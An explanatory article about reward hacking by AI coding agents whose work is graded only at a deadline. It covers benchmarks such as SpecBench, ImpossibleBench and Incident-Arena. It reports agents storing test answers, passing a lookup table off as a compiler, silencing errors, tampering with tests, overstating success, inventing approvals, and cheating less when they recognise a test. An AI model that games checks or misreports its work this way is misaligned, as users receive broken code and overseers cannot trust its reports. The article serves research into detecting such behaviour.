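# Cosmetic and fragile task completion when results are checked only at a deadline

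## What can go wrong when a task is graded once, at a deadline?

A deadline check is a single evaluation, at a known time, that determines the whole grade, like a school exam. AI developers often train and test systems that write software this way. The system gets a task, works on it for minutes or hours, and submits its code, which an automatic grader then tests and scores. The score doesn't change if the code breaks a week later. Work that only looked finished, or was bound to break, can therefore earn the same score as durable work, which keeps doing what the user asked for under ordinary use and change.

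### Agents, rewards and episodes

In AI research, an agent is a program that chooses actions one after another to complete a task. A coding agent is usually a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with tools for editing files, running commands and reading the results. Its reward is a number that measures how well an attempt went. An episode is one attempt, from first action to last, and only rewards given during an episode count towards its total.

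In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it so that behaviour that earned high reward becomes more likely. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, break the method into three steps. The designers construct a reward signal meant to express their satisfaction, write an algorithm that learns to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, and make sure that solving the task yields more reward than anything else the agent could do. The last step is much the hardest because it must hold for every action open to the agent, including those nobody thought of.

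For coding agents, the reward usually comes from tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, describes a typical arrangement. The agent receives a written issue and a fixed version of a project's code, which it edits. The grading program then discards the agent's changes to any file that the hidden tests touch, adds those tests and runs them. Some of the tests failed before the agent's edits and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. Tests that the agent never sees are called held-out tests, and those it can run while it works are called visible tests.

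The score is often all or nothing. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, gives most kinds of step a reward of 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. Code that would last for years therefore gets no higher reward than code that barely passes.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that passing tests is a stand-in for working code. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stand-in without doing what it was meant to measure. The danger grows when the same grader supplies the rewards for training. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including successful cheating, so an agent may learn to pass the grader instead of solving the task. *HACKTRACE* (2026) starts from this risk and presents a method for detecting such behaviour.

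### Why designers want tasks to end

Tasks are graded at a deadline partly for convenience. Training cannot use an attempt until it has a score, and waiting a month for each score would slow training down.

Having an agent maximise reward only up to a deadline may also make it safer. Cohen and colleagues argue that a very capable agent that maximised reward over its whole lifetime would do best to seize control of the source of its reward and neutralise anyone able to take it back. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe a design meant to remove this motive, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode. BoMAI chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world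 until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward, so power outside the room is useless to it. The opening of the door is BoMAI's evaluation horizon, the latest time at which an event can still change the agent's grade.

The argument depends on BoMAI learning that the outside world cannot affect its reward. It might instead infer that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the door opens. To address this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favor models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Given an assumption about how much memory the dangerous models need, they prove that BoMAI probably ends up with a harmless one. The result holds only in the limit, and BoMAI needs far too much computation to run. Ordinary coding agents also don't work in a sealed room, so for them the argument supports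 only the weaker claim that an agent has less reason to interfere with what happens after its grade is final.

The same paper describes a drawback of this design. An operator who asks BoMAI for a solution gives it an incentive to supply a convincing one, and correctness counts only as far as the operator can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people can discover the fault later and return to the next episode better prepared. That may well be right about the risk of catastrophe, but it does little for someone who relied on the faulty solution in the meantime. The discovery also comes too late to change the grade, because nothing after the evaluation horizon affects the reward. The agent therefore loses no reward if the solution breaks a minute or a year after that point.

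### One request, four bad results

Suppose a firm's expense program reads dates written like "2026-03-05", and the firm asks a coding agent to make it accept "5 Mar" as well, meaning 5 March of the current year. The check consists of six visible tests, each with one date in the new form. A grader runs them at five o'clock one afternoon in 2026, and all six must pass.

The agent might hand in code that looks up each of the six test dates in a list and returns the right answer stored beside it. The code has no way to read a date, so an employee who types "7 Apr" on Thursday gets an error. This is cosmetic completion, which is work that looks finished at the check but never did what the firm asked.

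Cosmetic completion can happen even when there are no tests to cheat on. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes its author's experience of giving large, loosely specified tasks to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The model often skipped the trickier parts and then reported the task as complete, with a long list of things done and sometimes neat checkmarks. In such cases, a person or another AI system checks the work by reading the summary.

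Suppose instead that the agent writes a real date reader that handles any day and month. The expense program already accepts ranges such as "2026-03-05 to 2026-03-09", but "5 Mar to 9 Mar" fails because the agent never connected the new code to the part that handles ranges. This is fragile completion, in which the work does what the firm asked in the cases the tests cover but fails under other inputs, later changes or ordinary use. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the same pattern in much larger programs. When their coding agents built a database, they often wrote separate code for each kind of query instruction. One such database passed every visible test, each of which used a single instruction, but only 35% of the held-out tests, which combined instructions in one query.

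An agent can also make a temporary fix, which works when it is checked but stops working later. For example, the date reader might work everywhere, including on ranges, but with the year hard-coded as 2026. Its answers would be right until the end of 31 December and a year out after that.

Tests that check for temporary fixes often find them. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in running business applications and gave agents an hour to repair them. After each agent finished, the grader kept traffic flowing, then restarted the affected service or set off the fault's trigger again. Agents failed in 1,948 of 3,000 trials. In 782 of those failures (about 40%), the change was in place when the agent declared itself done but did not survive the restart or the next trigger. The failure categories overlap, so some of the 782 had other defects too, but a grader that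 checked only at the moment of declaration would have missed this defect in all of them.

In the last version, the program takes the year from the computer's clock and every date works, this year and next, so the employees notice nothing wrong. But the agent has pasted the same twenty lines into each of the nine places where the program reads a date. When the firm wants the program to accept dates written as "5.3." for its German office a month later, someone has to find and change all nine copies. The agent has left extra work for whoever uses, repairs or extends the program after the check. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) describe a comparable case in *SlopCodeBench*. A code-search tool built on simple text patterns works until a new requirement calls for matching the structure of the code, and then the whole design has to be replaced. They argue that most benchmarks for coding agents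 undermeasure this failure because they present the complete specification once and never add later requirements.

All four versions score 1. So does a date reader with none of these faults.

### Missing cases and missing times

A deadline check tests a handful of inputs at a single time, so it can miss a fault in two ways. The work may already give a wrong answer at the deadline for an input that wasn't tested. Or it may give the right answer for every input at the deadline, then a wrong answer for some of them later.

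The list of six answers and the reader that fails on ranges both mishandle some inputs. Neither program changed between five o'clock and Thursday, when the employee typed "7 Apr". A seventh test at the deadline would have exposed the fault in the list. To the firm, though, both programs seem to have broken after delivery. Later use covers many more cases than the tests did, so it keeps exposing faults that were there all along. A count of failures after delivery combines these faults with ones that developed later, so the count alone can't show that only a later check would have found them.

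Zhao and colleagues measured missing cases by running visible and held-out tests on the same finished code. They wrote the held-out tests to demand nothing beyond the original specification. Ageing therefore did not contribute to the difference between the two pass rates, which was 65 percentage points for the database above. Missing cases will not necessarily disappear as agents improve. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that for today's coding agents, reliable checking has become harder than producing a complicated candidate solution.

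The constant 2026 causes errors only at certain times, so no date that an employee could type on the afternoon of the check would reveal the fault. A tester could reveal it that afternoon by setting the computer's clock forward to January, much as Fu and colleagues restarted a service instead of waiting for it to restart by itself. This method works for later events that somebody has foreseen.

The nine pasted copies fit the scheme badly because they never give a wrong answer. Their fault shows up as extra work when a new request arrives after *T*. A reviewer who read the code at five o'clock could have predicted this, but the six tests check only what the program returns.

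### Three causes of the same bad result

Go back to the date reader that fails on ranges. Three quite different agents could have written it, line for line.

One of them could not do better. It tried to follow the code for ranges, misunderstood it and believed the job was done. Zhao and colleagues' results show signs of this kind of inability. Weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap barely changed on several tasks, and they take this as a sign that the combinations were hard to build. They call the whole gap "reward hacking", but they also describe the database failure as not deliberate and report that deliberate exploits were rare. Their figure measures how far visible tests overstate the quality of the work, whether or not the overstatement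 was intended.

Another agent was able to look for problems beyond the tests but wasn't in the habit of doing so. Over many training tasks, it had earned full reward by stopping once the tests passed and nothing extra by looking further. It now stops there without any thought of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can behave in ways that reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. The Redwood essay leans towards this explanation for unfinished work that a model presents as finished. Its author suspects a jumble of heuristics learned from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks, more than a salient plan to deceive.

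The remaining agent worked out that the six tests contained no ranges and that the grade would close at five, so it left the ranges alone. An experiment by Højmark and colleagues suggests that models can act on beliefs about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through its training, before any safety training, and trained copies further on invented documents. For some copies, the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For others, they implied the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40%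 and 24%. The late version thus mostly followed the grader's supposed preference over the leadership's. The documents covered what the grader rewards but not when it checks, so the experiment makes planning around a deadline more credible without demonstrating it.

Only the habit and the plan come from the incentive. If the firm announced that it would also grade the program in January, an agent that plans around checks could change its behaviour at once. An agent with the habit would change after enough training under the new rule. The agent that misunderstood the code would hand in the same work as before and need more skill or help.

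It is impossible to tell from the broken program alone which of these agents wrote it. Højmark and colleagues point out more generally that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the intended goal wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Redwood's author concedes that many of the essay's examples could be problems of capability as much as of alignment (whether the system is trying to do what people want). But when the author asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not, which counts against plain inability. The author cannot say whether that knowledge played any part while the model was working.

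The record of how the agent worked provides better evidence. Under the rubric in *FrogNano*, reviewers judge separately whether the agent attempted a cheat and whether the attempt could have changed the score, so a failed attempt still counts as evidence about the agent. Fu and colleagues also reviewed their transcripts, using a language model as judge, for strategies aimed at passing the checks, such as deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a durable repair. In some cases, different judges agreed poorly.

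## Why does a deadline make later breakage free to the agent?

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, treat a deadline as part of the scoring rather than part of the environment. They point out that a starter's pistol also marks a moment in time, and that it differs from a deadline only in what an agent gains by acting before or after that moment.

In the model, an agent's actions take an environment through a series of states, and a utility function U assigns a number to each series. U describes the problem that the agent's designer has to solve.

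Write U(A, t) for the utility of following a sequence of actions A up to time t, and t_d for the deadline. Slightly simplified, a task has a fixed deadline if it meets two conditions:

- Finishing early earns nothing extra. If A hands in an answer at some time t before the deadline, and B hands in the same answer at t_d, then U(A, t) = U(B, t_d).
- The ranking at the deadline is final. If U(A, t_d) ≤ U(B, t_d), then U(A, t) ≤ U(B, t) at every later time t.

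Actions after the deadline therefore have no effect on utility. If two sequences of actions match up to t_d and differ afterwards, they have equal utility at the deadline. Each is then at most as good as the other, so the ranking condition keeps them equal from then on. The agent gets the same utility whether it repairs its work after the deadline or breaks it.

A patch that the agent applies at noon and that fails next Tuesday is a slightly different case, because the agent acted before the deadline and only the effect came after it. A grade computed at five o'clock can't take Tuesday's failure into account, though a utility function over whole histories could still penalize it.

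### Why the grade is a tie

Let T be the time of the check and o_T everything that the evaluator observes at that time. For the expense program, o_T is six test results. The grade is R(o_T), where R is the rule that turns an observation into a number. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and it makes each possible observation o more or less likely. If P_π(o) is the probability of observing o under that policy, the expected grade is

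J(π) = Σ_o P_π(o) · R(o)

The policy affects this sum only through the probabilities P_π(o). Two policies that produce the same observations with the same probabilities therefore get the same expected grade, even if one leaves a program that runs for ten years and the other leaves one that fails overnight.

An evaluator can guess at the future from what is visible at T and mark down work that looks flimsy. That guess becomes part of R, but work that looks the same still gets the same guess. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies a similar problem with events that have already happened but that the evaluator didn't see. In its example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and a person judges it by reading a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second piece, the agent may have skipped it, or it may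 have tried, failed and hidden the error. The person can't tell which, so both get the same score.

That score depends on how suspicious the person is. Lang and colleagues calculated how strongly the person must suspect a hidden error before hiding one no longer benefits the agent, and in their small simulations the trained agent switched to honest logging at the predicted point. Suspicion can therefore discourage a trick that leaves a visible gap, but it can't help the person tell a durable repair from a patch when the two look identical at T.

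### What effort does to the tie

Suppose a web service keeps crashing, and an agent can either find and remove the cause or add a patch that holds for about a week. Passing the check earns 20 points, minus 10 for the effort of the durable repair or 4 for the effort of the patch. Both pass at the deadline, so the agent nets 10 points from the durable repair and 16 from the patch.

If the service then goes down in the second week and the firm loses the equivalent of 50 points, that loss appears in neither sum, so the breakage is free to the agent. A bigger reward for passing doesn't remove the patch's advantage. At 200 points, the agent nets 190 from the repair and 196 from the patch, which still leads by the 6 points of effort it saves.

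Extra effort can reduce a coding agent's reward in several ways. The designers may penalize long attempts, or a time limit may cut off the longer job before it is done. A larger edit also has more chances to break a test that used to pass. If none of this applies, the two policies earn exactly the same reward. Training then doesn't push the agent towards or away from durable work, so its existing habits determine what it does.

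### From indifference to borrowing

An agent that prefers the patch need not want the service to fail. Suppose it could choose between two patches that each lower its grade by 4 points, one lasting a week and the other for years. An agent that wanted to do damage would pick the first, and might even accept a larger deduction to get it. An agent that maximises its grade has no preference, and if the lasting patch lowered its grade by only 3 points, it would choose that one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same distinction about side effects, arguing that an objective that covers one aspect of the environment can amount to indifference about the rest, and that an agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage.

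Indifference to the future does the most damage when the present and the future draw on the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world, all competing for limited resources, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at some point, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly to increase one that counts, so it would not yet have settled.

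With a deadline check, the omitted attribute is the condition of the work after T. The theorem assumes that more of any included attribute, such as profit or speed, always raises the objective. A pass-or-fail grade stops rising once the work passes, so the agent sacrifices the work's later condition only as far as doing so helps it pass or saves effort.

The simplest resource for an agent to divert is time, since every hour spent on passing the tests is an hour not spent on making the code easy to change. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such cases to a problem that the economists Holmström and Milgrom described in 1991. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. An agent can also use up computer memory. A program that never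 releases the memory it has used may run slightly faster and pass a one-minute test, but crash after two weeks.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state game. The agent starts in A, where waiting earns nothing. Jumping to B earns 1 point, but the agent then cannot leave and loses 1 point on each later step. In a five-step game, an agent that jumps at once ends with 1 − 4 = −3 points, while one that waits four steps and then jumps ends with 1. The best policy is therefore to jump on the last step. If the game ran for ten more steps, that same jump would leave the agent at −9.

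Similar behaviour appeared in a simulated robot called Hopper, which earns reward by hopping forward. Agents that were given the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward at the end. This gained some distance, but they would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Losing their balance didn't reduce their reward, because they could earn none after the time limit.

The researchers also trained agents in short episodes without treating the time limit as the end of the task. At the cut-off, they added an estimate of the reward the agent could still have earned from its last position. An agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. The lunge therefore came from giving the last position no value, since short episodes alone did not cause it. This remedy is harder to apply to software. A hopping robot passes through much the same positions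 throughout an episode, so it can learn what they are worth before the cut-off. A coding agent whose episodes end when it hands in the code never sees that code in use.

Agents can also stop cooperating at the deadline. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The models knew there would be ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and fell to 0% in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. The agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) began to defect slightly in round 9 and chose the most profitable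 selfish move in the final round.

Agents have a similar opportunity in the business simulation described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. An agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its bank balance at the end. A refund in the last week lowers that balance, and any customer loyalty it earns comes too late to raise it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in a competitive run, Anthropic's model reached a record average balance of $11,182 while breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Ignoring complaints can also be profitable in the middle of a year, so the result doesn't show that the deadline caused the behavior.

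### How much will the agent borrow?

Economists have worked out a price for this kind of borrowing. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, models managers who can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by cutting back on customer service. Each extra dollar they bring forward costs more than the last. A manager plans to sell a fraction s of their shares at this year's price and keep the rest. If r is the firm's discount rate (the yearly return that investors require) and a is the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast future ones, the manager keeps borrowing until the last dollar costs

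(1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + s·a/r)

dollars next year. With r at 10% and a at 0.2, a manager who sells no shares stops at $1.10, the efficient level. One who sells a tenth of them goes on to about $1.47, and one who sells half goes on to $4.40. As s approaches 1, the price that the manager will accept grows without limit. An agent graded once at a deadline is in that position, because it has no stake at all in what comes afterwards.

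In Stein's model, investors expect inflated earnings and discount for them. Managers still borrow from future earnings, because a manager who stopped would suffer the same discount on honest figures. Similarly, if a grader knew that agents often hand in patches and marked all passing work down by 5 points, the agent would still net 11 from the patch and only 5 from the durable repair. The borrowing persists in Stein's model only because outsiders can't observe it directly.

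### When the incentive disappears

Sometimes doing the job properly is also the easiest way to pass. With six visible dates, an agent can easily store six answers. If the grader instead drew thousands of dates that the agent had never seen, writing a program that reads dates would take less work than writing a list long enough to cover them. In the web service example, if the agent lost 3 points for the durable repair and 4 for the patch, it would choose the repair. It would do so without valuing durability, and it would go back to the patch if the patch lost it fewer points.

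The incentive also disappears if the check can observe durability directly, such as by restarting the service before grading it, because the patch and the repair then produce different observations. The check doesn't have to be perfect. If the patch passes with probability p and the repair always passes, the agent's expected payoff is 20p − 4 from the patch and 10 from the repair, so the repair has the higher expected payoff when p is below 0.7. With such a check, a larger reward also helps. Raising it to 200 points raises that threshold to 0.97.

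The remaining exception is an agent that doesn't maximise its grade. The formula for J(π) describes which policies score well, but a trained model may follow a different policy out of habit. In Affonso's games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round, where defecting would have earned it more. It also mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning in that round. Affonso interprets this as the model valuing cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that the model doesn't apply end-of-game reasoning to such choices.

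That alternative matters because a more capable model might start to reason about the end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual number of tokens in an openly announced final round, at all but one of the settings tested. It concludes that the model doesn't reason backwards from the end at all, and suggests that larger models may be able to. In Affonso's data, though, the company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size did. Cooperation also didn't carry over reliably from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

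These games measure how finished models behave when a prompt offers them points, not whether a habit of making proper repairs would survive further training on a deadline check. That training would weaken the habit if the model sometimes tried a patch and the reward subtracted for effort, because the patch would then net 16 and the repair 10. If the model never tried a patch, training would have none to reinforce. If the reward ignored effort, the patch and the repair would tie, so training wouldn't weaken the habit even if the model tried both.

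## How do coding agents produce work that only looks finished?

Coding agents can pass a check with work that does little or nothing of what the user asked. They write special cases for the tested inputs, store the expected answers in tables, build features that work separately but not together, suppress error messages, or claim to have done more than they did. Some of these take deliberate effort, while others are ordinary bad programming that the tests miss.

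### Stored answers, disconnected parts and silenced errors

An agent can special-case a test with a single line of code. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that obtained a task's hidden tests, saw which error message they expected, and wrote that exact message into its code.

An agent can replace a whole program with special cases. Zhao and colleagues asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions that a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored what each one printed in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program by a fingerprint of its text and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out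 ones.

The database that passed only 35% of its held-out tests had a more ordinary fault. Its code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups kept no shared record of which columns existed. If a query joined employees to departments and then grouped by a department column, the grouping code couldn't find that column.

An agent can also leave a fault in place and turn off the warning about it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, describes an agent facing errors from a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data before a program runs. The agent wrote a loop that added a line to the files in two directories so that the checker would skip them. In its written reasoning, the agent had mentioned fixing all the problems but chose the quicker option.

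In other cases, the agent's report is misleading. Transluce mentions an agent that declared a code change ready to merge into the project's main version, although it had never started the required reviews. Agents sometimes also tamper with the tests or the grading program, so that the score no longer depends on the work.

### What SpecBench measures

*SpecBench*, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, measures how much visible tests overstate the work, which single cases don't show. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a simple data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' own version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The held-out tests combine those features as a real user would. The researchers' own version of each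 program passes both sets of tests, so a full score is possible.

Their measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The table presented as a compiler has a gap of 97 points. A small gap doesn't mean that a program works, because a program that fails half the tests in each set has a gap of zero.

The researchers ran Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, which they paired with models from several other companies. Nearly all of them scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts.

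The worst gaps grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten stay at or below, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the paper's abstract says 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But size is a poor predictor of any one result, because the trend accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

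Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of possible interactions between features, which grows much faster than the number of features. The benchmark's make-up probably adds to it, because the larger programs have about nine times as much code but almost the same number of visible tests. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while those over 25,000 lines average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests. The rise might be less steep for a developer who wrote more tests as a program grew.

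### More attempts and more tests

One might expect an agent to improve a poor first version if given more time. In *SpecBench*, an outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and chose which version to continue from. One method revised a single version in sequence. Another did the same but kept the version with the best visible score, and a third, AIDE, branched out from the best version so far.

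None of them reliably closed the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. The most severe gaps also persisted and often grew. With the extra steps, agents could patch more individual features, which raised the visible score without connecting the features to one another.

The compiler run shows how a search can discard better work. Before producing the table, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE selected the table because it compared the versions only by their scores on the visible tests.

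An earlier version of the same research found a similar pattern in code for graphics chips. The agents could see a score for how fast a small piece of code ran alone, while a hidden measure tracked how fast a whole AI model trained using that code. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was higher than the share that improved on the hidden one by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and 57.8 points after a hundred.

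The researchers also had the model review its own history for signs that it was exploiting the measure. When they triggered a review after each new best score, the share of graphics tasks with a visible gain but no real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of scheduling and packing problems, the same reviews raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Adding tests of combined features to the visible set had equally mixed results. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, about the weight of one of that task's 11 held-out tests. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that required conflicting changes to tightly connected code. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed.

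### Gaming, inability or a missing test?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, arguing that a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. The database result suggests that some agents could connect the features once a test required it. Where extra tests changed nothing, it is more likely that the agents weren't able to do the work.

A coding agent may also miss a requirement because the tests it works against don't cover it. *SpecBench* gives an example from another C compiler, 186,000 lines long, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision and against a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed that whole suite. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, and nearly all of the shortfall came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. For example,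 it accepted a program that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard suite hadn't exposed this omission because it contains only valid programs.

This case also complicates the benchmark's claim that its held-out tests only combine features that the visible tests cover. For the compiler task, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, while the visible tests cover features such as pointers and functions. A compiler that handled every valid program perfectly but rejected nothing would have a gap of about 20 points. It would violate the definition of C, but the gap could arise without any gaming. Held-out tests may also detect gaming less reliably than reading the code directly. Zhao and colleagues cite EvilGenie, a benchmark in which language model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did.

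### Tests that an honest agent must fail

Researchers can separate gaming from inability by setting tasks that no honest agent can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) does this by changing tests so that they contradict the specification. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have equally many even and odd digits. Between 10 and 20, with k equal to 3, only 12 and 18 qualify, but the researchers changed the expected answer from 2 to 3. Any function that passes the changed test must therefore violate the specification.

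Another version of the benchmark keeps the original test and adds a second one with a different expected answer. Agents were told to prioritize the specification over the tests and, under the strictest instructions, to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. Incapable agents and honest agents both score zero, so inability can't explain a high score.

OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer. SWE-bench is a collection of bugs from real software projects. GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one altered answer. The puzzles involved a single file and the agents had no tools, so task size is not the only possible reason for the difference. OpenAI's models mostly passed the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer by writing a special case for the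 altered test.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. The loosest wording told the agent to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, which is impossible, so an agent that passed them was still obeying half of the request. Under the strictest wording, an agent could not justify passing the tests this way. The strictest wording helped much less on the real software bugs, where GPT-5 still passed 54% of the contradictory tasks, compared with 66% under a looser prompt.

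Asking an agent not to cheat may have no effect. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 test by the evaluation organisation METR, in which a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and 95% when it included a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

*Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depends on what it believes about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points. Inability or a fixed habit of stopping early wouldn't vary with these beliefs. Yuqian Fu describes the same behavior from the training side in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. Agents reasoned in writing about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and declared the task done once those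 passed. This is one researcher's account and gives no rates, but it describes agents that stop as soon as they expect to pass the check.

Rogero lists the results on stronger models as mixed, and the difference between gaming and inability may also explain why. In *SpecBench*, stronger models have smaller gaps. *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating among more capable models, except within the Claude family, where newer models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. A stronger model can build more of what the specification requires, which shrinks the *SpecBench* gap. It is also better at finding a way past an impossible test, so the same model could show both trends.

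### What the newest models do

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now more than a year old. AI companies publish more recent figures in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes a test with impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking* summarises the results. The model gamed 37.5% of the problems with no special instruction and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.0% and 37.5%. The newer model cheated somewhat less often without the instruction, and the instruction reduced its cheating noticeably more.

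OpenAI treats a related problem as deception of the user. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on coding deception under that heading, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has one on "blocker deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report by The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failed coding work twice as often in OpenAI's internal testing. Owen doesn't identify the model used for comparison, and a doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, so the claim supports little beyond a warning that newer models don't always improve.

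*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also from November, on tasks that each offer a tempting shortcut. Fable cheated in about 10% of attempts on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. The few cheating verdicts at first looked like mistakes by the automatic grader, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions were so reassuring. Closer inspection showed that Fable had misstated the numbers in its code, and that the difference affected what the code did.

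The low rate may also depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in 7% when peralice added a sentence at the start saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task.

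A low cheating rate in an obvious test may understate how much the same model cheats in ordinary work, and Anthropic's own measurements give this concern some support. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the company's system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, while Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. cheema complains that the card gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

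### Overstated success in real sessions

Transluce avoided this problem by studying sessions where people used agents for their own work. Most of the evidence comes from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of coding sessions by open-source developers, and the rest comes from Transluce's internal use. Transluce used a language model to assess, among other things, whether the agent in each transcript had overstated its success or how much it had checked.

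It found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 *SWE-chat* sessions and 5.7% of 3,627 internal sessions. It rated 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions as severe because the false claim had serious consequences or was flagrant, such as invented test results. In some severe cases, the agent said a review had passed when it was still incomplete, or made up a person's approval.

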